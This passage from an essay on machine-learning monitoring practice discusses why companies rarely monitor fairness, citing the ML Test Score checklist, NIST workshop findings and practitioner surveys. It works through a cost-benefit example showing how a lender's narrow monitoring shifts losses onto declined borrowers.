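Teams that don't know what to monitor may copy a checklist. An influential one is *The ML Test Score*, which Eric Breck and colleagues at Google published in 2017. It has 28 tests in four groups of seven. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and a full point for automating it. The seven monitoring tests cover changes in data sources, invalid inputs, mismatches between training and serving features, outdated models, numerical errors, worsening speed or memory use, and a loss of prediction quality on live data.

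None of the checklist's seven monitoring tests covers fairness. The checklist does include a test of how a model treats different groups of people, but lists it under model development. A team could therefore run that test before release, never compare groups again, and still get full marks for monitoring.

The NIST report's six categories are broader: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance, and large-scale impacts. Fairness has no category of its own. One workshop participant asked how to tell whether some groups suffer more adverse events than others, and Rao and colleagues put this question under large-scale impacts. A company that divided the work by category might assign fairness to the people responsible for compliance or large-scale impacts, or might not assign it to anyone.

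Tools can also keep coverage narrow. Respondents to the 2025 survey often used Prometheus and Grafana, general-purpose programs that record and chart measurements from running software. These can chart an approval ratio as easily as memory use, but someone has to calculate the ratio first. Respondents who monitored fairness typically relied on specialised tools, and Naveed and colleagues suggest that the extra effort of setting these up may be one reason so few did. The market is also hard to navigate. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the workshop findings, describes AI monitoring as "a vast and fragmented space". Workshop participants mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are easiest to get.

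But a lack of tools can't be the whole explanation, since 17 sources in the 2026 review offered ways to monitor fairness or other aspects of responsible AI. An older study suggests that knowing about such tools isn't enough either. In *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring*, Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi (2022) interviewed 13 practitioners who were developing monitoring tools or needed them. Asked which aspects of monitoring they needed, all 13 mentioned model performance and data drift, while only five emphasised fairness, bias and model versions. One of the five said that some of their models needed this monitoring, which is reasonable if the others don't affect people.

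Two of the three researchers worked for Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring software, and the sample is small and predates ChatGPT. Still, these practitioners were more likely than most to know that fairness monitoring was possible. They also wanted tools that they could adapt to their own field and that made clear what to do. A chart showing an approval ratio of 0.78 doesn't make clear whether to change the model, the address rule or neither.

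### Limited access to a supplier's model

A lender that buys credit scores may be unable to compute reliable feature attributions, because it can't see how the supplier calculated the scores. Participants in the NIST workshops similarly complained that they couldn't see how other companies' AI applications work. Rao and colleagues also cite an exercise in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without access failed.

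The supplier, by contrast, can examine the model but may not know who got a loan or who repaid it. The two companies could combine their records, but privacy law or promises to customers may prevent this. If employees use an AI service through personal accounts, their employer may have no records at all.

Limited access to a model convincingly explains why companies don't monitor explanations and internal signals, but it doesn't prevent them from monitoring decisions or fairness. A lender, for example, still knows whom it approved and, if it has group labels, can calculate each group's approval rate without any information about the model.

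### Incentives not to look

Fear of creating evidence for a lawsuit may discourage companies from measuring disparities, but the practitioner studies offer little direct support for this. Participants in the NIST workshops said some organisations have an incentive to withhold information that is useful to society but unfavourable to them. That incentive concerns publishing results, and a company can measure a disparity without publishing it. However, few people would admit in a survey that they avoided measuring fairness for legal reasons.

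Legal risk can also encourage a company to find a disparity before a regulator does. But Meta and Upstart began measuring only after outside pressure. This fits the idea that companies have little reason of their own to look for disparities, though two cases can't show how common this is.

A simpler explanation is that companies often don't bear the cost of the problems they fail to notice. A payment company that misses a fraud may lose money. But a lender that declines someone who would have repaid loses perhaps $300 in profit, while the applicant may have to take a much more expensive loan elsewhere. One workshop participant complained that developers and users of AI had too few requirements or incentives to worry about harm to people. Another said that companies won't build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them. Those customers are usually not the people the model turns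 down.

### Is narrow monitoring sensible economy?

Teams may have good reason to keep coverage narrow, since nobody can monitor everything and a few good signals might catch most faults. The focus groups provide some support for this. Prediction statistics worked as a general alarm because faults in the data or the software often changed the predictions too. One team discovered that a feature was arriving empty after noticing that its model was handling far fewer requests than usual.

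There is also little evidence that additional monitors are worth their cost. Only nine of the 78 approaches and tools in the 2026 review came with an evaluation in live production, and another 24 had only offline or controlled tests. Most of the evaluations measured technical performance, such as detection accuracy or speed, and few measured whether monitoring helped staff or improved business results. Managers deciding whether to buy another monitoring product therefore rarely have good evidence that it works.

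But the lack of evidence applies just as much to many monitors companies already use, so it is a reason to test monitors before relying on them and doesn't justify preferring drift tests to fairness tests. Naveed and colleagues recommend deliberately introducing faults to see whether a monitoring system finds them and identifies the cause. The lender could replay last year's applications with a broken income feature, or with a rule that excludes one group, and see which alarms go off.

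Even a careful calculation can favour too little monitoring if it includes only the company's own losses. If $p$ is the yearly probability of a fault, $S$ the saving from catching it early and $C$ the yearly cost of the monitor, the monitor is worth having when

$$p\times S>C$$

Suppose a monthly comparison of approval rates costs a lender $5,000 a year in staff time. Each year there is a 1% chance of a fault that wrongly declines 100 good borrowers a month. The comparison would shorten the fault from 12 months to two, saving 1,000 good loans worth $300,000 to the lender. The expected saving is 1% of that, or $3,000 a year, so the lender is better off without the comparison.

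If each of those borrowers would otherwise lose $1,000, for example through higher interest elsewhere, early detection also saves them $1 million. Their expected saving is $10,000 a year, which brings the total expected saving to $13,000, well above the monitor's cost. Narrow monitoring saves the lender money only because the borrowers bear most of the losses.

A narrow set of monitors is easiest to defend when mistakes are minor and reversible, outcomes arrive quickly for every case, and the organisation itself bears the losses. A model that ranks products in an online shop is a good example, as long as customers can still search for everything. The shop sees within hours whether sales fall, and a bad ranking does little lasting harm. It may be enough to check for missing data, chart the model's outputs and track daily sales. A factory could also use few monitors for a model that predicts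 pump failures if there is a backup pump and every breakdown is recorded. It would need more if a failed pump could injure someone.

The lender's model meets none of these conditions. Refusals can do lasting harm, the lender never sees whether declined applicants would have repaid, and the applicants can't tell whether a fault caused the refusal. An overall figure can also hide a severe fault in a small group. Suppose 5% of the lender's 10,000 monthly applicants belong to one group, and a fault cuts their approval rate from 60% to 30%. The overall rate falls only from 60% to 58.5%, which an ordinary change in who applies could easily cause, but 150 people a month would lose a loan they should have got. Comparing the group's approval rate with the previous month's would reveal the fault immediately, because chance alone would rarely move a rate based on 500 applicants by more than about six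 percentage points.
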